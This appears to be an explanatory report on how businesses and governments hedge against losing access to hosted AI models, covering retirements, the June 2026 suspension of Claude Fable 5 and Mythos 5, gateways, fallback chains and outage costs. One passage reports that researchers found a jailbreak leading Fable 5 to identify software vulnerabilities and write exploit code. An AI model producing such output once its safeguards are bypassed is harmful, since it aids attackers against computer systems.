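# How businesses and governments hedge against losing access to AI models

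## How access to an AI model is lost, and who can switch one off

Many businesses and public bodies rely on AI models for work such as customer service and software development. They often use a model through a provider, a company that runs the model and sells access to it over the internet. The provider may shut down the version in use, change the terms or close the customer's account. A government may order access cut off, or the provider's computers may fail. This report calls any loss of access that the customer did not choose a withdrawal. Customers can hedge against withdrawal by preparing in advance, for instance by keeping a second model ready, negotiating notice periods or running a model on their own hardware. Governments hedge too, for their own agencies and for their economies, since a few American companies run the strongest models.

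In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models for every customer in a single evening.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and the model cannot run without them. The provider of a hosted model keeps the file on machines it owns or rents. The customer has only an account and a key, a string of characters that identifies the account, and so cannot run the model without the provider. When a request arrives, the provider's servers check the key, check that the account may use the model, and often screen the content before running the model.

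A company that installs a program on its own computers can usually keep using it after the vendor stops supporting it. With a hosted model, the provider's systems must authorize every request, and that authorization can fail for trivial reasons. On July 17, 2026, a faulty billing check wrongly required usage credits and kept customers from selecting the model Claude Fable 5 for about 1.2 hours, according to *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), an entry on the outage-tracking site IsDown.

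The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. The developer may stop offering downloads or release no further versions, but it cannot switch off copies that other people already hold. In return for this independence, users have to supply the hardware and staff to run the model.

### Who decides, and with how much warning

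Providers routinely end access to their own models. They retire model versions on dates announced beforehand. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model will not be retired before June 9, 2027, and will have a "legacy" period of at least six months. Changes to subscriptions come faster. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it gave subscribers two weeks' notice that it would remove the model from their plans on June 23, after which they would have to buy usage credits. Providers also choose whom to serve. Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries before any government told it to, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

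The provider's government can order it to stop offering a model or ask it to limit access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request and delayed the full public launch. Other customers kept the access they already had, but had to delay any plans that depended on the new model.

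The customer's own government may cut off access, as the United States did in February 2026 when it banned Anthropic's products from federal use. The model remains available to customers the ban doesn't cover.

Cloud hosts and resellers can also cut off access to a model. Many organisations buy models through the cloud company that already stores their data, so withdrawing a model involves that company's systems too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the notice in which AWS told customers on the evening of June 12 that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the two models "for all users in all regions". Netlify, a web-hosting company, resells models through a gateway, which is software that routes requests from applications to different models. By the next morning, Netlify was warning that requests to Fable 5 were failing there too, as Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026)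 records. Customers could therefore lose an Anthropic model even if they had no contract with Anthropic, and buying it through a different company would not have helped.

Access can be lost through a technical fault, without anyone deciding to cut it off. On June 23, 2026, a fault raised error rates across several Claude models, affecting the chat website, the programming tool and the interface that other companies' software uses. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026), the fix came 34 minutes after the first notice. An outage like this gives no warning, but it usually ends before a customer could move its work elsewhere by hand.

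Customers tend to get less warning when someone other than the provider decides to cut off a model. A provider that retires a model knows the date and has strong commercial reasons to tell its customers early. Under a government order, the provider may have only hours itself, which leaves it no notice to pass on. Some customers are more exposed than they realise. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, singles out integrations that automatically adopt the latest model. These integrations can come to depend on a model within days of its launch, without anyone in the organisation having decided that they should.

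### When the model stays up and the terms change

Customers can also lose access to a model that is still running if the provider attaches a condition they cannot accept. Many business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic required this data to be kept for 30 days on every platform, including cloud hosts'. Its reason was that some attacks are spread over many requests and accounts, so checking each request alone would miss them.

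For customers that could not agree to the data retention requirement, the effect was much like a shutdown. AWS documentation shows that an account with the wrong retention setting sees Fable 5 listed as "unavailable". Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

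Customers got the data-retention rule softened, though it took most of the summer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped design the system and that it will roll out in phases from the autumn, with zero retention for eligible customers in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a support page that was current in November 2026, still gives 30 days' retention as the default for Fable 5 and its two successors, and describes the zero-retention option as a temporary arrangement that Anthropic "may modify or withdraw". A bank that adopted Fable because of this exception therefore depends on Anthropic to keep both the exception and the model available.

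### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitored its traffic, and when they detected a request about a topic such as hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure.

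On Thursday evening Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could do the same.

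Axios, drawing on sources on both sides, reported that officials spent hours that Friday morning trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1pm Eastern time, according to a source at the company, the government called and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain. The written directive arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) shows the suspension on the company's public status page by 8:50pm. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived.

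The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any foreign national access, wherever that person was, "until further notice". It did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off for Americans. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times, quotes the sentence that set out the requirement. That sentence covers "deemed exports", the term in US law for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

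An order restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models ended access for everyone, because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Better identity checks at login would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig point out that the restriction also applied to requests from a customer's internal tools and automated agents, where the provider typically sees the company's key, not the person making the request. The only sure way to comply that evening was to stop both models completely. Every other Anthropic model, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could still fall back on another model from the same provider.

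The legality of the order was still in dispute while the models were off. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the government does not publish such letters, and this one was unprecedented in its breadth. Export-control experts told Reuters, in a report that Dawn carried, that companies generally do not export AI models, because users reach them remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog treats as unsettled whether a provider that answers a prompt from abroad has "exported" anything. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).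 Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied with the order while saying publicly that it disagreed.

Access came back in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 alone, and only for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5, the model that ordinary businesses used, stayed off until Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30 and Anthropic restored it worldwide on July 1. The Japanese company Classmethod got responses from it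 through AWS the same day, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

Fable 5 behaved somewhat differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests. The company warned that some routine coding and debugging would temporarily go to Opus 4.8, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A software team that had tuned its tools to Fable 5 in the second week of June therefore had reason to test them again in July.

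The June 30 letter also came with conditions. Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. The letter does not define a change in circumstances, and Anthropic has no control over one. Spencer Fane also found no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal, and no protection for the customers whose business the order had interrupted.

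The risk extends beyond one company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed review by other departments. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for new models. In June, an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Anthropic alone has released two more generations of models since then.

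### The safety argument for an off switch

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI, Sobhan reports. Some arguments about AI safety, however, depend on an off switch, meaning the ability of a provider, or of a government acting through it, to stop a model for many users at once. They hold that someone must be able to stop a model already in use, because it may turn out to be dangerous only after its release. Anthropic itself doubts that any provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A hosted model can be stopped because its weights sit on machines that a few companies control. But the off switch works only if copies of the weights have not spread, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Substitutes of similar ability must also not be widely available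 without safeguards, or people misusing the first model will move to another. Anthropic was concerned about such substitutes when it set Fable 5's classifiers to catch distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's answers, which it feared would spread near-frontier abilities without the appropriate safeguards. Even in its protest of June 12, the company held that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process with clear rules. Customers hedging against the loss of a model, however, want copies and substitutes to be available.

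## Finding where an organisation depends on one provider

An organisation can't prepare a substitute for a model it doesn't know it uses. A software team can build a model into a product, an employee can automate a task with one, or a supplier can add one to a program the organisation already uses. Hedging therefore starts with an inventory that lists every workflow that calls a model, what each workflow depends on, and how long the organisation could do without it.

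### Building the inventory

The models that an organisation pays for directly are the easiest to find. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that customers can download their usage, broken down by API key and model. Someone then has to trace each key to the workflow that uses it and name a person responsible. Searching the organisation's source code for model names will also find programs that run only at the end of a quarter or year and so don't appear in last month's usage.

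Models inside bought software don't appear on an organisation's AI bills, because the supplier calls them. Some suppliers leave customers to replace a retired model themselves. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of that company's automation software that any workflow set to Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. Other suppliers choose when to remove a model for all their customers. GitHub planned to drop Gemini 2.5 Pro from its programming assistant, Copilot, on July 31, 2026, according to AInauten News' *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), although Google kept the model running for its direct customers until December 1. An organisation therefore has to ask each supplier which models its product uses, whether the customer can change them, and how the supplier will announce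 a retirement.

An in-house IT department can be a supplier of this kind too. On March 19, 2026, the RWTH Aachen IT Center gave users at the German university 12 days' notice that they would lose GPT-4o and its smaller version, both in the chat service and in programs that used an API key (*Default Model Update*, 2026). Any research group that had built an analysis on GPT-4o through this service needed to follow the IT center's blog to learn of the cutoff, because OpenAI's own schedule keeps versions of GPT-4o available until January 2027.

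For each workflow, the inventory should record the exact model name, the provider, the cloud or reseller, and the countries whose governments could cut off access. The exact name matters because providers often sell a model under both a dated name, which always refers to the same version, and an alias, which can move to a newer one. Google pointed the alias "gemini-flash-latest" at one model in January 2026 and at another in May. Retirement notices can be unclear about which name they cover. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer running the dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether the alias would shut down too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed only the dated name in August 2026 but included both by November.

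A provider's home government can restrict access to a model even when the model runs in another country. The US order of June 2026 applied to an American provider and to foreign users everywhere, so a European company using an American model was just as exposed if the data centre was in Europe. The inventory should note the provider's home country, the country where the model runs, and whether such an order could exclude any of the workflow's users.

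The next step is to rank the workflows by what would stop if the model became unavailable. Spending is a poor guide, because a cheap model that sorts urgent messages from patients may matter far more than an expensive one that drafts advertisements. It helps to separate work that would stop from work that people could do by hand more slowly. For each workflow, the manager responsible for the result then sets a tolerable outage, the longest interruption the organisation could accept. If switching to another model would take longer than that, the workflow needs a substitute prepared in advance.

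A hypothetical insurer in Munich might record in its inventory that its claims department drafts letters with Claude Opus 4.5, which it buys through Amazon's cloud and runs in Frankfurt, and that the provider is American. Staff could write the letters themselves at a third of the speed, but the backlog would breach the insurer's deadlines after ten days, so it can tolerate an outage of ten days at most. If the insurer needs three weeks to test and approve another model, it would have to start before an outage to be sure of switching in time.

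### How much notice the sellers give

Each entry in the inventory needs a retirement date, or at least the earliest possible one. The date depends on the seller as well as the model, because clouds that resell models, including Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and DigitalOcean, set their own dates. OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods, and *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) summarises Google's practice.

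| Seller | Stated notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models, plus a "not sooner than" date for each |
| Google's Gemini API | An earliest shutdown date for each general model; at least 2 weeks for previews |
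| Google Cloud | A date announced once the next stable version is out; no new access in the final month |
| Microsoft (Azure) | A date for each model; some models have no deprecation period before it |
| Amazon Bedrock | Its own dates; for Claude Fable 5, a legacy period of at least 6 months |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days, which it may adjust for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |

Providers can give less notice than these periods suggest. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Those three months are apparently half the notice its policy promises for generally available models, and a poster on the OpenAI Developer Community forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI also allows itself a faster timeline when safety or compliance requires one. Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

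A provider can also shorten the notice period in its policy. In a version of *Model Deprecations* from about autumn 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed availability for at least a year after launch. Its record of past retirements shows that it gave users of Claude Opus 3 about six months' notice in June 2025, but six weeks later gave users of Claude Sonnet 3.5 just 76 days. Customers who want a notice period that the provider can't change alone have to negotiate one.

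Providers can also reverse informal assurances quickly. On September 18, 2026, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". On November 2, it deprecated two of them with 29 days' notice before shutdown, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Providers occasionally postpone retirements. In September 2026, Google Cloud delayed the retirement of one image model by more than five months, less than three weeks before it was due, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

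Sellers can retire the same model on different dates. Microsoft scheduled standard deployments of GPT-4o to end on March 31, 2026, the day RWTH Aachen's users lost it, and those of GPT-4.1 to end on October 14, according to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. Google scheduled its image generator Imagen 4 to end on June 30, 2026, on Google Cloud, but on August 17 in the Gemini API. Anthropic emails affected customers of its own API but tells those who buy through a cloud provider to check the dates themselves.

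Google also ends some models without shutting off requests to them. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after its general release, and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since December 1, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 3.8 Flash prices. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejects some settings that 2.5 Pro accepted, so some requests fail while others are answered by a different model. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that this is worse for customers than a shutdown, which produces obvious errors on the first day. It is worse at least for an organisation that monitors only for errors. But rerouting keeps most simple uses running, so a customer who prepared for neither rerouting nor a shutdown may prefer it.

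### How customers respond to retirements

Many customers replace an AI model or service only after it has shut down. Kim, a researcher at Myongji University in South Korea, searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to a program) that moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and services. Kim found 22,555 such commits in 17,703 projects from 2024 to September 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched a retirement on the providers' official lists, and 3,933 of those concerned a model or service that had already shut down.

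Keyword matching produces errors, so two people independently labelled a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed that 62% were real migrations away from a retired model. Many of the rest only updated a list of model names, or moved to that model rather than away from it. These false matches were more common before shutdown dates than after. Correcting for this raised the share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The median change came 39 days after the shutdown.

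Longer notice was associated with earlier migration. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations from its models came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, and only 13% came late. But leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, while leaving a model often just means changing a name, and Kim suggests that the bigger job may have encouraged planning. Users of an early OpenAI model that could read images had six months' notice, yet 97% of their migrations came late. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, with a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. A second analysis, of individual commits, found that the odds of a late migration were roughly three quarters lower when notice was about 2.7 times as long. The Assistants API probably accounts for much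 of that effect.

A late migration, made after the model was shut down, does not always mean that something had broken. The developer may have stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up the code later, the application may have had no active users, or the provider may have kept answering requests for a while. The two readers classed 40% of late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14% as tidying of model lists. If the 40% applies to all late migrations, about a third of all migrations repaired something that had already failed. The true share may be higher because developers don't always describe the fault they are fixing.

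In 8% of the real migrations, the program masked the error, for instance by returning an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A workflow like that would pass a check that tests only whether the system responds.

The fixes were usually small, but in 94% of cases developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name into the program. If they had kept the name in a settings file, they would have had to change only one line. About a quarter of the migrations changed the name in three or more files. More complex applications needed more work. The median migration added 6 lines where the program only sent prompts and 693 where it used a fine-tuned model, which the customer had trained further on its own data. That training becomes useless when the underlying model is retired, so an inventory should mark fine-tuned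 models separately.

Customers rarely switched provider when a model was retired. Among migrations that named the new model, 8% moved to another provider and 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Experience with retirements also helped little. In 85 projects that went through two or more, 73% of changes were late at the first retirement and 73% at subsequent ones, although the fixes for subsequent retirements came sooner after the shutdown.

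Kim concludes that an existing gateway or similar layer made the fix smaller but no earlier. The evidence on timing is fairly clear, since 70% of migrations with such a layer came after shutdown, compared with 72% of those without one. The evidence on size is weaker. Projects that already had a layer added a median of 20 lines, compared with 164 in projects that built one during the migration and 8 in projects that had none, but projects with a gateway may simply be larger. A gateway also can't switch to a new model unless someone has configured which one to use. Only 3% of the migrations involved a gateway that was already in place.

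These figures describe public code, and companies may behave differently. Many public projects earn nothing, so nobody loses money while they are broken. A bank has staff on call and a supplier to ring, but it also has to get changes approved and runs bought software it can't edit. Kim found that popular projects were as late as obscure ones, which suggests that having more users alone doesn't make developers prepare. The search also missed projects that never recovered and those whose developers didn't name the old model when they saved the change. The 82% is therefore good evidence that developers often overlook retirement notices, but a poor estimate of how often a large company's systems fail.

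Some developers missed retirement dates because the provider's emails went to the contractor who had created the account, and several learned of a retirement from an error message. Kim therefore recommends an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the providers' retirement lists and blocks new releases until someone has dealt with an approaching date. OpenAI already publishes its shutdown dates in a form that software can read, which makes this check easier to build.

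### Estimating what an outage would cost

The inventory shows which workflows are exposed, and a rough calculation shows how much a hedge is worth. Suppose a workflow earns or saves $40,000 a day. Its model retires once a year, and because the team reacts late, each retirement costs five days of work. There is also a 5% chance each year of an 18-day suspension, about as long as Fable 5 was off in 2026. The expected yearly loss is the daily value multiplied by the expected number of lost days:

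- Retirements: 1 × 5 × $40,000 = $200,000
- Suspensions: 0.05 × 18 × $40,000 = $36,000

If the organisation keeps a standby, a substitute it has already tested and connected, that cuts either outage to one day, the expected loss falls from $236,000 to $42,000 a year. Of the $194,000 saved, $160,000 comes from retirements. The standby is worth having if its annual cost, including the staff time to keep it tested, is less than $194,000.

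All these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Saved on retirements | Saved on suspensions | Total yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160,000 | $34,000 | $194,000 |
| The model retires every second year | $80,000 | $34,000 | $114,000 |
| The team plans ahead and loses one day per retirement | $0 | $34,000 | $34,000 |
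| The yearly chance of suspension is 25% | $160,000 | $170,000 | $330,000 |
| The first two days of any outage cost nothing | $120,000 | $32,000 | $152,000 |
| The standby delivers 80% of the normal value | $128,000 | $27,200 | $155,200 |
| Half of all suspensions disable the standby too | $160,000 | $17,000 | $177,000 |

Planning ahead for retirements makes the most difference. A team that tracks retirement dates and tests the successor in time saves the full $160,000 without paying for a permanent standby, and it can usually stay with the same provider. That leaves the $34,000 for suspensions, which may not cover the cost of keeping a second provider's model ready. For this workflow, a standby would save as much on suspensions as on badly managed retirements only if the chance of a suspension reached about 24% a year.

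Nobody has enough cases to say whether 5% is right. The suspension of June 2026 is one event, and the chance probably differs between providers, countries and models. An organisation can instead calculate how likely a suspension must be for a standby to pay for itself. If its retirements are under control and a standby costs $100,000 a year, the chance of an 18-day suspension must be above about 15%. Managers can then discuss whether they think the chance is that high.

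The estimate for suspensions also assumes that the standby stays available. A shared cause, meaning one event that disables several supposedly independent models, could make both the main model and the standby unavailable. Two models on the same cloud can fail together, and one government order could stop two American providers. An organisation can check for this in the inventory's cloud and country columns before it pays for the standby.

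The average loss is a poor guide for an organisation that couldn't survive the bad year. The $36,000 averages nineteen years with no loss and one with a loss of $720,000. A large company can absorb the larger loss, but a small firm whose only product runs on the model might not survive the 18 days. The small firm may reasonably pay more for a standby than it expects to save, much as people buy fire insurance that costs more than their average loss. For a public service such as an emergency line, the daily value in dollars may mean little, and it is better to base the decision on how long an outage the service can tolerate.

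## Routing requests across several models

If a workflow can tolerate a day's outage, someone can switch it to a standby model by changing the model's name in a settings file and restarting the application. After the federal ban on Anthropic's products in February 2026, VentureBeat (2026) advised companies to keep a "warm standby" and to be able to change provider within 24 hours. If a workflow can tolerate only a few minutes' outage, a gateway between the applications and the models has to make the switch.

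### One request through a gateway

Suppose the Munich insurer puts a gateway between its application and Claude Opus 4.5, which drafts its claims letters. The application sends the request in a common format, usually the one OpenAI uses for its chat models, and the gateway rewrites it for the chosen provider. For Anthropic, for example, the gateway takes the standing instructions out of the conversation messages, where OpenAI's format puts them, and places them in a separate field.

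The gateway then checks whether the model is working, either by sending small test requests at intervals or by tracking whether recent requests succeeded. Test requests can miss problems, because a model that answers a one-line greeting may still fail on a fifty-page claims file.

If the model seems healthy, the gateway sends the request and starts a timer, because an overloaded service often hangs without returning an error. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied serious incidents in Microsoft's model-serving systems. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and about 40% of those failures were timeouts. A short time limit spares users a long wait when a service hangs, but it also cuts off long answers still in progress. Gateways can reduce this problem by timing the wait for the first words separately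 from the full answer.

Many faults last only seconds, so the gateway usually tries the same model again, but retries can prolong an outage if they all arrive together. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 automated agents against a simulated provider that had a momentary fault. All 100 retried at the same fixed interval and exceeded the provider's rate limit each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The remedy is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, which spreads the retries out.

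When failures continue, a circuit breaker stops the gateway from calling the model. The engineer Michael Nygard described this technique in 2007. The breaker counts recent errors, and when the count passes a threshold, the gateway sends all traffic elsewhere. After a pause, the breaker lets a few requests through, and if they succeed, normal traffic resumes.

While the breaker is open, the gateway works down its fallback chain, the ordered list of models to try. The insurer's chain might start with Opus 4.5 on Amazon's cloud, followed by the same model bought directly from Anthropic, a model from the French company Mistral, and finally a queue for human staff.

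Standard error codes are an unreliable guide to when a gateway should try the next model in the chain. Saidel-Keesing reports in *Your AI Provider Is a Single Point of Failure* that requests to Fable 5 returned code 404, "not found", after the suspension in June 2026. A gateway that treats 404 as a mistyped model name will return the error to the application without trying the next model. Code 429 normally means that the customer has sent too many requests, so the usual response is to slow down. But on June 2, 2026, a fault caused OpenAI's systems to reject requests from its programming tool Codex with that code (OpenAI, 2026). Limiting the total waiting time, whatever the code, protects against misreading either one.

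A safety refusal differs from an outage because the service has worked and the model or its safeguards have declined the request. The gateway should therefore return the refusal to the application like any other answer, rather than sending the request to another model.

The gateway also logs which model answered, how many attempts it took, what they cost and the reason for any switch. If the insurer later finds an error in a letter, the log shows whether the substitute model wrote it and which other letters to check.

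### Buying, installing or writing a gateway

Organisations can buy a gateway as a service, run open-source software themselves or write a thin layer of their own.

| | Purchased service | Open-source software | Thin in-house layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenRouter, Portkey | LiteLLM | A small module shared by the organisation's applications |
| Main attraction | Quick to start; the vendor maintains it | Ready-made support for many providers, on the organisation's own machines | Little code to check or secure |
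| Main burden | One more company that can fail or change its terms | Updates, monitoring and spare copies | Keeping up with every change the providers make |
| Suits | Small teams that use many models | Organisations with staff to operate it | Simple requests to two or three models |

Some purchased gateways also resell the models on one bill, so the customer doesn't need a contract with each provider. This makes it easy to add a second model, but a customer without its own provider accounts loses every model if the gateway fails. A reseller also can't protect customers when a provider stops offering a model, as Netlify's customers found when they lost Fable 5.

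A thin in-house layer is often enough for an organisation that sends plain text to two providers. It takes a lot of work when applications stream answers word by word, let models use tools or need a third provider, because the team has to write and maintain features that LiteLLM already includes. Moving to LiteLLM later is fairly easy if every application already calls the layer rather than a provider directly.

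Users of any of these options still have to prepare a substitute model, and Kim found that projects with a routing layer replaced retired models just as late as projects without one.

### What a substitute cannot take over

Conversation history usually survives a switch between models because, in the common format, each request contains the whole conversation. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 750 failovers and checked whether the second model could recall a fact from earlier in the conversation. It could in 99.2% of cases when the gateway forwarded the full history, and in almost none under what they call the industry-standard method.

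Pandey and Singh's comparison is unfair to existing products. They work for Metriqual, a gateway vendor, and they programmed their baseline to delete everything except the user's last message. By their own account, LiteLLM and Portkey forward the same request to the next provider, which would include any history the application had sent. Conversation history is at risk when an application leaves it on the provider's servers and sends only a reference to it. The application can't retrieve that history during an outage, so it should keep its own copy.

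Tool calls are harder to move between providers. To look up a policy number, for example, a model returns a structured request, and the application runs the search and sends back the result. Providers structure these requests differently, and translating between the formats can introduce errors. In one LiteLLM bug that Pandey and Singh describe, a model running on Ollama, a program for self-hosting, requested several tools at once. LiteLLM gave every call the same number, so the application joined their contents into one unreadable string. The error appeared only at the next turn of the conversation and looked like a network fault.

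Other things stay behind with the old provider:

- Providers cache the processed form of long instructions that customers send repeatedly, and charge less for reusing it. A substitute starts with an empty cache, so its first requests are slower and dearer, just as the full load arrives.
- A fine-tuned version usually runs only where the customer trained it. The organisation can keep the training data and train the substitute in advance, but it pays for that work twice.
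- Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and many document-search systems rely on them. Numbers from two embedding models aren't comparable, so a switch means processing the whole collection again. Since embedding models are often small, hosting one in-house avoids the problem fairly cheaply.
- Agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, may save notes for later sessions. Another model can read notes that the organisation stores as plain text, but may be unable to use the provider's own memory service.
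- Built-in features such as web search, code execution and file storage vary. The gateway can reject a request that needs a missing feature or send it without the feature, and the second option may produce a worse answer with no warning.

A provider's built-in search may take one call, while the equivalent elsewhere takes three: search, fetch the pages, then ask the model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a circuit breaker can't generate such a sequence because it handles one service call at a time, so someone has to build the longer route beforehand. Sara Landi Tortoli, an AI consultant quoted in LeadDev's *AI models can disappear overnight* (2026), recommends designing tools, memory, permissions, prompts and routing independently and plugging in the model last. That makes all these parts easier to move, but it means giving up some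 conveniences that providers offer.

### Choosing the second model

The easiest backup to set up is an older model from the same provider. It uses the same account, contract and request format, and most prompts need little change. It would have been enough during the suspension of Fable 5. But it becomes unavailable if the provider does, and the provider may retire it before the model it backs up.

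A backup model from a rival provider protects an organisation if it loses access to its main provider entirely. But the organisation has to maintain a second contract, data-protection review and set of prompts, and test whether the model does the work well enough. A federal agency that had to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026 could not fall back on an older Claude model, so a rival's was the obvious replacement.

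No provider can remotely stop a self-hosted model, but its weak points are quality and capacity. Hardware that can handle the full load sits mostly idle until an outage, so some organisations may prefer a smaller installation that serves only their most urgent work.

| What happens | Older model, same provider | Rival's model | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider withdraws one model | Available | Available | Available |
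| The provider fails or closes the account | Lost | Available | Available |
| A cloud region fails | Lost if it runs there | Lost if it runs there | Lost if it runs there |
| A US order stops several American providers | Probably lost | Lost if the order covers it | Still runs, though the order may affect its lawful use |

A fallback chain can include both an older model from the same provider and a rival's model. Trying the older model first keeps most switches simple, and the rival's model covers the rarer case of losing the provider altogether. This order only works if the gateway moves on quickly when both of the provider's models fail.

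### How often both models fail together

If two services are each up 99.5% of the time and fail independently, each is down for 0.5% of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 44 hours. Both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. A shared cause that disables both for 0.1% of the time would alone take them down together for 8.76 hours a year.

| Arrangement | Time without any model, per year |
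|---|---|
| One service | 44 hours |
| Two independent services | 13 minutes |
| Three independent services | 4 seconds |
| Two services and a shared cause | 9 hours |
| Three services and the same shared cause | 8.8 hours |

A second service still removes four-fifths of the downtime in this example. The third saves only 13 minutes, so the money would be better spent on reducing the shared cause of outages, for instance by moving one model to a different cloud.

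The 0.1% is an assumption, but a single outage can account for much of it. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, had an outage of about five and a half hours, or 0.06% of a year. It disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). A change to the permissions of a database inside Cloudflare triggered the outage, according to Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025). The two rival AI companies both relied on Cloudflare, a supplier that few of their customers would have listed in an inventory.

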